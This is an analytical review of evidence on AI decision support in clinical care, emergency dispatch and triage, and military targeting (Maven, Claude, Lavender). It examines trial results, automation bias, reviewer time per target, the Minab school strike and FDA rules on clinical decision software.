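In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts, and the analysis covered 9,347 patients. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common with AI, after adjustment.

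| Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Correct antibiotic use | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 | 0.67 to 1.08 |
| Patient identified as at risk of diabetes | 0.88 | 0.78 to 0.98 |

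Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, yet the adjusted odds ratio favours AI. This is probably because the researchers randomised officers rather than patients, so the two groups saw very different numbers of patients at each clinic. At one clinic, the AI group treated 1,088 people and the control group 401. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where the AI group saw most of its patients, that group can look worse overall while doing better within each clinic. After adjustment, the best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, but the data are also compatible with no benefit or slight harm.

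Some of the improvement in diagnosis may be in what officers wrote down rather than in what they understood or did, because experts rated 2,000 consultations from the notes, and AI Consult works by prompting officers to correct their notes. The results for particular conditions support this caution. Officers with AI used antibiotics correctly about as often as those without it, found no more cases of high blood pressure, and identified slightly fewer people at risk of diabetes.

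There are at least two other reasons why better notes might not have reduced treatment failure. First, 98% of patients recovered without a recorded failure, which left little room for improvement. Second, two weeks is too short to see some of the benefits. Michigan Public describes an officer who, after an alert, listened to an infant's chest and heard signs of a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. She thinks she would otherwise have sent the child home. An untreated defect might not have caused trouble within 14 days, so finding one might not change the trial's main outcome.

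The officers' response to the alerts was probably a further obstacle. Experts reviewed 1,000 consultations with red alerts and rated the model's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 of them, and as unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 consultations, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's decision unjustified in 716. At least 521 of those decisions involved rejecting the advice or following it only in part, since officers followed it fully in only 195 consultations. This is algorithm aversion in a working clinic, though some officers may have known things about the patient or the drugs in stock that were not in the notes.

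The tool cost about four US cents per patient, so even a small benefit could be worth having. Reviewers identified no serious harm caused by the tool. Several of the researchers work at the University of Birmingham, and some of the others work for Penda Health. The university cautions that the findings may not apply to richer countries, where the standard of care is already high.

### When the machine takes the history

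In all these arrangements a person examined the patient or wrote up the case, but newer systems gather the information themselves. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, published in *Nature* in June 2026, describes one called MIRA, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from 2024. The researchers tested it in a simulated hospital record system on more than 500 emergency cases from a database of real patients. MIRA questioned a simulated patient by chat, ordered and interpreted tests, reached a diagnosis and then prescribed drugs, scheduled procedures or arranged an admission. It had 11 software tools, which together offered more than 85,000 possible choices.

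On the 311 cases that doctors also attempted, MIRA's diagnosis was right 87.8% of the time and the doctors' 78.1%, according to the Hindustan Times. The comparison is better evidence about reasoning than about consultation, because a second language model played the patient and could answer only from the history in the original notes. A real doctor had already found out what mattered and written it down. Real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and mention important symptoms only at the end of the visit. The cases also covered only eight diagnoses, far fewer than an emergency department sees.

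TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) calls MIRA a "co-pilot", but no doctor worked with it in the test. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports on a study by researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which an OpenAI reasoning model diagnosed real emergency patients from their records. The model did better overall than two experienced physicians who had the same information. No doctor worked with the model in that study either, so neither study measured what a doctor would add.

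In one proposal for combining AI and doctors, the AI questions the patient and drafts a summary, a list of possible diagnoses and a plan. A doctor then approves or changes the draft before the patient acts on it. Google DeepMind announced research in April 2026 on an "AI co-clinician" that would work with patients under a physician's supervision, according to the newsletter Dose of AI's *The Proof Problem* (2026).

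The evidence that AI can conduct such consultations is more developed than the evidence that doctors can check them. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* reports that Google's conversational system AMIE matched and sometimes outperformed 21 primary care physicians on treatment and test ordering in 100 simulated cases, each spanning several visits. The study did not test physicians as reviewers of AMIE's work. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* notes that AMIE and MIRA both ran on models that were already outdated when the studies appeared. Current systems may therefore do better at the consultation itself, but a better model does not by itself make the review easier.

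A doctor reviewing an AI's summary of a consultation will find it much harder to spot a question the AI never asked than a diagnosis that doesn't fit the summary. If the AI did not ask a feverish patient about recent travel, the summary may describe an ordinary flu and contain nothing that points to malaria. A commander who sees only the targets that software has left on the list has much the same problem. Reading a full transcript or spending a few minutes with the patient would help the doctor, but both use up the time that the arrangement is meant to save. A useful trial would leave important questions out of some consultations and count how often the reviewing doctors noticed.

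## Emergency and battlefield triage

Triage means sorting patients by urgency when a team cannot treat them all at once. In an emergency, a doctor may have no time to read a transcript or question the patient again, and information often arrives while the team is already making decisions. When an ambulance brings in an injured child, the trauma team may know only her age, how the accident happened and a few vital signs. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* that software will probably get most of the information at the same time as the doctors, or later. Screening software, by contrast, can finish its analysis before a radiologist opens the scan.

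Doctors may also disagree about what triage is for. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, a 2023 study, some physicians said the goal was to maximise benefit, while others put the most urgent patients first. Several said that part of the judgment comes from experience and can't be quantified. If two patients need the last ventilator, these physicians could choose differently even when they agree on the facts.

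Software can interrupt a person with an alert, recommend an action for them to accept or reject, or summarise the evidence and let them draw the conclusion.

### An alert during an emergency call

Someone whose heart has stopped needs chest compressions at once. An emergency dispatcher can talk the caller through them, but only after recognising the cardiac arrest. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen in 2018 and 2019. Every second, it estimated the probability of an arrest from the words spoken so far. When the estimate passed a threshold, an alert either appeared on the dispatcher's main screen or stayed hidden, at random. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were to send an ambulance and a vehicle with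 a physician immediately.

Across all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers detected 77.5%. But showing dispatchers the software's alerts made little difference. The table covers only confirmed arrests that the software detected.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
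| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. A rough calculation from the counts puts the effect on recognition between 2 points worse and 7 points better, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

The effect was small partly because the software and the dispatchers mostly recognised the same arrests. Even with the alert hidden, dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the table, so obeying every alert could have added at most 9.5 points. The researchers had planned the trial's size around a 10-point difference.

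Most alerts were also false. Fewer than 1% of calls concerned an arrest, so although the software wrongly flagged only 2.6% of the others, 82% of the alerts that dispatchers saw were false alarms. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the software gave no reasons for its alerts. Dispatchers could therefore check an alert only by questioning the caller, which was already their job. They recognised the arrest about 20 seconds after the software flagged it when they could see the alert, and 22 seconds after when the alert was hidden.

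In the group with alerts, dispatchers recognised 296 cardiac arrests but began instructions for compressions in 206 calls. Some callers could not reach the patient, so a better detector would not have helped them.

Blomberg and colleagues calculated what would have happened if dispatchers had followed every alert, including those hidden from them. Dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest. That would have increased such dispatches by only 2.7%. Whether a service would accept this increase might depend on whether it has ambulances to spare. The researchers suggest more training to get dispatchers to comply, but training would not reduce false alarms.

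Software can also rank patients against one another, which avoids setting a threshold for an alarm. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, describe a randomised trial of this approach in Sweden. The trial covered low-priority patients when there were not enough ambulances for everyone who needed one. Nurses prioritised some patients with the help of risk scores and others in the usual way. Such trials are still rare. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a 2026 review, classified five studies as dispatch support, and only one was a randomised trial.

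### A recommendation for the triage nurse

Emergency departments commonly give each arriving patient an urgency level from 1, the most urgent, to 5. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* describes software that recommends a level within seconds. The software uses details such as age, vital signs and the main complaint to estimate how likely the patient is to die or need intensive care, to need emergency surgery, and to be admitted. If either of the first two risks is high enough, it recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it uses the chance of admission to choose among levels 3 to 5. The nurse sees the reasons in plain language and can choose a different level.

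In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, Boğa (2026) randomly assigned 18,000 adults to one of three triage systems. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with the AI-supported system than with the Manchester Triage System, a widely used set of rules. The complication rate was 4.4%, compared with 10.3%.

An effect this large needs independent confirmation before a hospital relies on it. Triage changes who receives care first, but survival depends mostly on the care that follows. The study also compared whole systems, so its results don't show how much of the effect came from the AI's advice rather than from other differences between them.

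### A summary, with or without a recommendation

Mastrianni and colleagues compared an evidence summary alone with one followed by a recommendation. They recruited 35 surgeons, physicians and other trained staff from six American health systems. Each worked through 12 cases based on real injured children and decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or certain other procedures. The researchers analysed only the decisions on transfusion and brain surgery.

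A recorded voice gave the ambulance report and examination findings in about 90 seconds on average, and participants then had 30 seconds to finish. They had no AI support in three cases. In three others, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and marked abnormal results and changes in vital signs. In the remaining six, the same display added risk estimates and recommendations once the recording ended. The AI was simulated, and the researchers made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

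| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Summary against no support | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Summary and recommendation against no support | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Summary and recommendation against summary alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Only the second comparison was statistically significant. The experiment is therefore evidence that the full display is better than no support, but it does not show whether adding a recommendation to a summary helps. Neither display made people slower.

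The recommendations themselves may have contributed little. In 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, the participant moved on to the next case before it appeared. In the other 274, participants changed a wrong answer to a right one only 16 times. Final answers that participants chose before the recording ended were right 64% of the time with the full display and 55% with the summary alone, though the two displays were identical until then. The 64% figure excludes mistakes that participants later corrected, but there were too few of these to explain the whole gap, some of which may be due to chance.

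Participants who had seen a recommendation were more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. They kept a wrong answer in 51 of the 66 decisions where a correct recommendation contradicted it, and abandoned a correct answer in only two of the 31 where a wrong recommendation contradicted it.

Participants ranked both displays as more effective than no support, and preferred the full display to none. Eighteen said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. Some liked that the recommendations gave them a reason to stop and think. Others worried that overruling the AI could cause distrust within the team or count against them in court. They had fewer worries about the summary, which one surgical resident expected to be "pretty objective", but a summary can also mislead by emphasising the wrong finding. The displays left out information the team had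 not yet collected, and Mastrianni and colleagues suggest showing what is missing.

They also describe a dilemma about when the software should make a recommendation. An early recommendation can stop a team from preparing the wrong treatment, but it must be based on fewer facts. A later one is likely to be more accurate but may arrive after the team has decided. In about half the decisions, participants gave a first answer after hearing the ambulance report and first hospital vital signs but before hearing any examination findings.

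To determine the correct answers for scoring, two physicians independently judged whether patients in possible transfusion cases had needed blood. The researchers dropped four cases on which the physicians disagreed. Military researchers have focused on decisions where such disagreement is normal.

### Matching a medic's priorities

Through its *In the Moment* programme, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, investigates whether people are more willing to delegate decisions to an AI that shares their priorities. DARPA says the programme is concerned with fields such as medicine and security, where experts disagree and the facts are ambiguous. Turek (2024) defines the trust the programme seeks as a person's willingness to hand a difficult decision to an algorithm.

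The researchers first measure a person's priorities through difficult choices. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues on the evaluation team, lists four attributes. "Merit focus" is how much a medic considers a patient's moral responsibility for what happened, and "affiliation focus" is how much she favours her own unit. The other two are how much weight she gives her own safety, and whether she looks for more casualties or stays with those she has found.

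Researchers then set a language model to a target level on one or more attributes. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced triage scenarios for testing this, with each answer labelled high or low on an attribute. A model set to high risk aversion, for example, should pick the answer labelled high on that attribute. *ALIGN* (2025) sets the target level through instructions in the prompt, without retraining the model.

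Finally, the researchers calculate an alignment score. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest version, in which the AI scores 1 if it makes the same choice as the person in a similar scenario and 0 if it makes the opposite choice. The main evaluation compares the person's decisions across an assessment with the AI's.

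Matching a general tendency is easier than matching individual choices. Suppose a medic faces ten choices between a badly wounded attacker and a less badly wounded victim, and treats the victim first in six. An AI that also chooses the victim six times has the same overall merit focus, but it could disagree with her in up to eight of the ten cases.

### Would people delegate?

McVay and colleagues tested 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The researchers measured the staff's priorities, then showed them decisions by AIs that matched those priorities closely, matched them poorly or had not been adjusted. People trusted an AI more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust.

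The result for delegation looks stronger. Participants who were willing to delegate chose the aligned AI over the unadjusted one 85% of the time. But they had to pick one of the two, so the result doesn't show how many would have refused both.

Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern among 263 civilians with no medical training. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI had made the same choice as the participant. They also conclude that explanations help most when people already agree with the AI, but the interaction between explanation and agreement was not statistically significant.

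*Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) in March 2026, describes a related British exercise with service personnel. The exercise took place in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. Dstl used DARPA's methods to measure participants' priorities, first in written scenarios and then in virtual reality. The participants then reviewed triage decisions from a "medic" whose priorities either matched or conflicted with their own, and said whether they would delegate to that medic. Dstl's account included no results, and Langford reported in the UK Defence Journal that analysis was still under way.

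Participants learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. This kept their opinions of AI from affecting their answers, which is a good way to isolate the effect of shared priorities. But a medic in the field would know she was delegating to a machine, and might refuse to do so even if she would have accepted the same decisions from a colleague.

### Is a trusted medic the right standard?

Researchers working on *In the Moment* can argue that where experts disagree, matching the decisions of someone people trust is the best standard available. But trusted people can be wrong, and a decision with several defensible answers can still have indefensible ones.

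*ALIGN* includes an example in which a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both injured, the thief more seriously. The unadjusted model chooses to treat the thief first. The model set to a high level of "moral desert" chooses the other person, as intended, because of their greater "moral merit". On a battlefield, the equivalent choice would be to treat a lightly wounded comrade before a badly wounded enemy. The First Geneva Convention forbids this because it allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment.

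An AI that shares a medic's values may still misjudge injuries. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a decision to delegate should weigh an agent's values, the accuracy of its beliefs, and the actions available to it. Suppose one AI shares a medic's priorities in 95% of dilemmas but misjudges the injuries in 20% of them, while another shares her priorities in 85% and misjudges the injuries in 5%. If the two kinds of error are independent, and either leads to the wrong choice by her standards, the first AI chooses correctly 76% of the time and the second 81%, so she should delegate to the second even though its priorities are less like hers.

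The programme's aims make accuracy especially important. Kitware, a contractor, says in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that the second phase, which began in April 2025, aims at "human-off-the-loop delegation". Smith and colleagues argue that such delegation is urgently needed when a decision must be made within seconds and human oversight would cause an unacceptable delay. No one could then correct a mistaken injury assessment before it affected a casualty's care.

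An AI that closely copies a medic is a poor check on her because it would repeat her mistakes. It could extend her judgment to casualties she has no time to see, which is useful if she is good at triage. But if she tends to leave quiet patients until last, some of whom may be bleeding internally, the AI would also leave quiet patients until last among all the casualties it sorted.

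## Choosing military targets with AI support

Staff who approve a military target rarely see it for themselves. They judge it from images and records that other people and software have selected, whereas a medic who disagrees with triage software can go back and examine the casualty.

### The targeting cycle

The US military divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding means detecting something that might be a target, and fixing means establishing what it is and exactly where it is. Staff then track it in case it moves. In the target step, they decide whether to attack it and with what. Engaging means carrying out the attack, and assessing means checking the result.

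*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how American forces used the Maven Smart System at most of these steps.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Combines imagery, radar signals and communications, and marks possible targets | Decide where to look, and review the marked objects |
| Fix | Classifies the object, gives its location and summarises documents about it | Confirm the identification |
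| Track | Shows enemy positions on a shared map | Decide which objects to keep following |
| Target | Ranks targets and proposes a unit, a direction of attack and a weapon | Check that the attack is lawful, then approve or reject it |
| Engage | Sends the target data and the order to the unit | Fire |
| Assess | Goes through damage reports and drafts new target lists | Examine the damage and decide whether to strike again |

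Since late 2024, Maven has included Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic. Commanders can ask the combined system for a list of targets, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. After a strike, the system can use damage reports to produce a new list within minutes. This helps if the enemy repairs a radar overnight, but a mistake in a damage report can reach the next list just as quickly.

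Older figures suggest how much checking analysts once had to do in the "fix" step. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. At 60%, a batch of 1,000 labels would contain about 400 mistakes. Developers have had two years since then to improve the algorithms, so the figures can't be applied to the current system.

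Some targets don't go through all six steps in one operation. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. Known bases usually come from a list that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has compiled over decades. People may have found and fixed such a target years before a war, and reviewers would normally check it again in the day or two before the strike.

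### Claims about speed and staffing

The best-known staffing claim, from Probasco at Georgetown University, is that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the output of a wartime cell of more than 2,000. Kahn and colleagues describe the same improvement as a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately. The two descriptions agree if "time" means working hours per target. Neither means that a given target is struck a hundred times sooner after it is detected. The claim also compares a unit that developed its methods in exercises with one that fought two decades earlier, and equal output doesn't show that the smaller team made as few mistakes.

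The main claim about speed comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Maven. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she says Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. A review of her book, *Point, click, destroy*, attributes the fivefold increase to an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government. In the review, 5,000 is the number of targets that can be identified and hit in a day, whereas in GZERO Media it is the number the system can process.

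The figure of 5,000 is best understood as an official's estimate of capacity, because American forces have not struck targets at anything like that rate. By the White House's count, which Klare cites, they hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day.

### How long a reviewer would have

The time available to review each target is the reviewers' total working minutes divided by the number of targets. The table shows this for a hypothetical headquarters with 20 reviewers on duty at all times, which gives 28,800 working minutes a day.

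| Pace | Targets a day | Minutes per target |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the first 38 days in Iran | 340 | 85 |
| First day in Iran | 1,000 | 29 |
| Capacity claimed with language models | 5,000 | 5.8 |

Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes 20 people on duty at all hours, which takes 60 people in eight-hour shifts. If the headquarters had only 20 people in total, each working 12 hours a day, they would have under three minutes per target at the highest pace. They would also spend some of their time on proposals they rejected.

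A few minutes can be enough for some reviews. Radiologists often read a mammogram in less than a minute, but they have the relevant images in front of them. Someone reviewing a building may need to find a newer satellite image, search another database or call an analyst, and six minutes is too short for any of these.

Reviewers could instead divide their time unevenly. At 5,000 targets a day, spending one minute on each of 4,500 would leave about 49 minutes for each of the other 500. As with deferral in screening, this works only if someone can tell in advance which cases are doubtful.

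Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared. He had little idea why the software had flagged them, so he had little basis for telling good proposals from bad ones, although he may have accepted mostly good ones. His case alone doesn't show how common this behaviour is.

### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

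American officials had acknowledged before 2026 that they used Maven in combat. In February 2024, after strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, Central Command's chief technology officer told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify threats. Airwars calls this the first such public statement about individual American strikes.

Maven's use in the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026, is well established. According to Klare, senior officials said the Pentagon used it to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, spoke more generally of "a variety of advanced AI tools". Manson says in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the command did not name Maven to her, but that her other reporting confirmed its use.

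Claude's exact role is less certain. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents for Maven. A model that proposes a site has much more influence than one that summarises a file on a site already on the list, and press accounts do not establish which of these tasks Claude performed for any particular target.

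Hours before the strikes began, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic. Olson notes that the military had built Claude so deeply into its systems that removing it would take months.

The pace of the campaign is weak evidence of what AI contributed. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but Manson cautions that this "doesn't have to be because of AI". A military with enough aircraft and missiles could work quickly through a list of fixed sites that analysts had prepared over many years.

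Speed also has a limited effect on whether a campaign succeeds. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Cooper had reportedly told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Maven can help commanders strike a target faster, but they still have to work out whether destroying it helps end the war.

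### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to at least 175, most of them children. A UN-backed mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime there. The Pentagon investigated the strike but, according to O'Connor, had not released its findings by late November. Most of what the public knows comes from officials who spoke anonymously, many of them to Bloomberg for a report in September.

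NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays an account of how the school became a target. The school stood on land that had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images show walls and separate entrances in place by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings by 2018. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Guard facility in 2026.

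Staff then had several chances to catch the error. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Maven helped shorten much of the preparation of target lists from hours in earlier conflicts to minutes. The Pentagon had cut the teams that map where civilians are, and no member of those teams reviewed the site. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

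Early accounts had suggested that AI did not cause the error. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and analyse satellite photographs, and officials told the New York Times that the error was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology". Palantir still denies responsibility. In a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, it said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

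The March and September accounts can be reconciled. People created the wrong record and failed to correct it. If the investigators are right, other people then took the absence of a warning from Maven as a sign that the record was sound. That would be an error of omission, which can happen even when software works as its makers intended. Staff may therefore have relied on Maven too much, as the investigators say, even if Palantir is right that it did not malfunction.

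Nobody has established that AI put the school on the list. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not show an AI system independently deciding to attack it. Klare mentions a preliminary military assessment that someone had added the site to an AI-generated list without adequate supervision. Albergotti's sources think it was probably on the much older list that people had compiled. These accounts disagree about the step at which the software was involved, and the Pentagon's unpublished findings may be the only way to tell which is correct.

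It is also unclear whether more time would have saved the school, since it would have helped only if reviewers had used it to look beyond the main database. That database listed the site as a Guard facility, and a second reviewer reading the same entry would have added nothing. A current photograph, the 2019 note or an internet search would have supplied independent evidence. Albergotti reports that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in much more information.

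Palantir has since added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. We cannot tell how much safer the tools make the process without knowing how many of these anomalies were real errors and how many errors the tools missed. The tools could also encourage the same reliance on Maven that investigators criticised, because staff would have a better reason to assume that an unflagged target was sound.

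### Lavender and the seconds in dispute

Targeting software can also recommend people as targets. In Gaza, Israel used two decision support systems, Lavender and Gospel, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. According to early reports, people reviewing Lavender's output had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong. Citing a 2024 article by Dwoskin, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required under Israel's rules of engagement.

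A critic interviewed by Responsible Statecraft doubts that reviewers vet AI-generated targets thoroughly and suggests they might be unable to, because it is so hard to work out how the software reached its results. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) stresses instead that people make the final decisions in both Israeli systems. Neither source gives a measured review time, so the dispute over whether reviews take only seconds remains open.

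Even if reviewers had much more time, the confidence threshold would still determine many of the mistakes in advance. Suppose that 1,000 people on a list have, on average, a 95% chance of being combatants. About 50 of them are not combatants, and nobody knows which. A reviewer who looks for new evidence on each person may remove some of the 50, but one who only confirms that each rating is above the threshold will remove none. A commander who lowers the threshold therefore accepts more wrong nominations before the review begins.

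### An experiment with Australian cadets

It is rarely possible to tell from a military operation what would have happened without the software. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes an experiment by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues that could show this. Some military ethicists expect AI to reduce civilian casualties by helping soldiers distinguish fighters from civilians. Others fear that soldiers will defer to the machine, take less care because they can blame it, and gradually lose their skill at making moral decisions. Both views assume that soldiers will pay attention to the AI.

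In August and September 2024, the researchers had 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy act as gunners protecting a reconnaissance party. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds showing a stranger approaching or walking past the party, and decided whether to shoot by clicking a mouse. They could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels imitating those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it followed the rules of engagement and the law of war.

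The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. What the stranger carried mattered much more. In one set of clips, cadets were far less likely to decide correctly when he held a camera than when he held a rifle. If the published estimates come from a standard logistic model, they imply that in the sharper footage cadets chose correctly about 93% of the time for the rifle and about 29% for the camera, meaning they usually shot the man when he held a camera.

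Correct labels therefore had plenty of room to help in those clips, but there was no sign that they did. This is evidence against the hope that labelling a scene is enough to prevent mistaken shootings. It is also some evidence against the fear of blind deference, as is the low rate of automation bias in the West Point experiment. But with only 81 participants, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

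Dobos and colleagues had also told the cadets that the labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels. They suggest that people simply trust their own eyes more than the labels. If so, the finding may not apply to staff in a headquarters. The cadets could see the stranger, but the staff who approved the strike on Minab could not see the school unless they asked for a recent image. People who cannot see a target directly have less evidence to check the software's output against, and may defer to it more.

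### What an approval proves

Oliverio reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 argued that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. An approval button records that someone agreed to a strike, but not whether that person understood the proposal, had time to check it or could realistically have rejected it.

The military says that commanders decide. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling senators that spring, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Cooper has likewise said that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when. These statements answer the charge that machines are choosing whom to kill, and nothing reported about Iran contradicts them. But the witnesses accept that a person approves each strike, and their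 question about what that approval is worth remains unanswered.

The Minab strike illustrates the gap between the two positions. People could have had full authority over the strike without knowing that the site was a school. Keeping the decision with a commander makes clear who is responsible but gives her no new information about the target.

Better evidence of control would include how long reviewers spent on each proposal, which sources they opened and how many proposals they rejected. A low rejection rate is ambiguous on its own, because the list may be excellent or the reviewers may not really be checking it. Someone also has to find out afterwards what the strikes hit. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the answer later matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. Without that check, he said, "you can't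 say whether your tools are making things better or worse".

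## How regulators and armed forces define the machine's role

A person's approval of a machine's proposal means little if they had no real chance to check it. Medical regulators have therefore begun to specify what a clinician must be able to find out, and how much testing a machine needs before it acts with less supervision. Military rules mostly cover weapons and contain much less about the software that proposes targets.

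### When medical software escapes regulation

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software can count as a device. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued in January, explains how it interprets the exclusion. A software function must meet four conditions:

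1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or advises a health professional without replacing or directing her judgment.
4. It enables her to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

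Under the first condition, software that reads mammograms is always a device subject to FDA oversight, even if a radiologist makes every decision. Software that works only from the radiologist's written report may not be a device. The legal distinction is therefore different from the distinction between support and autonomy.

The fourth condition comes closest to testing who is really deciding. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how they built and tested it, and which patients their data came from. The output should also alert the clinician to missing or unexpected patient data.

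Software for critical, urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA also cites automation bias, which it expects to increase when people must act quickly. By this reasoning, the software that sent cardiac arrest alerts to Danish dispatchers would count as a medical device in the United States.

Software that gives a single specific diagnosis or treatment instruction fails the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* identifies this as a relaxation of the 2022 guidance. The table gives some of the FDA's examples, each with a change that would bring the software back under oversight.

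| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA oversight applies |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and past treatment | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Also analyses the image |
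| Recommends a course of care for chronic back pain | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury |

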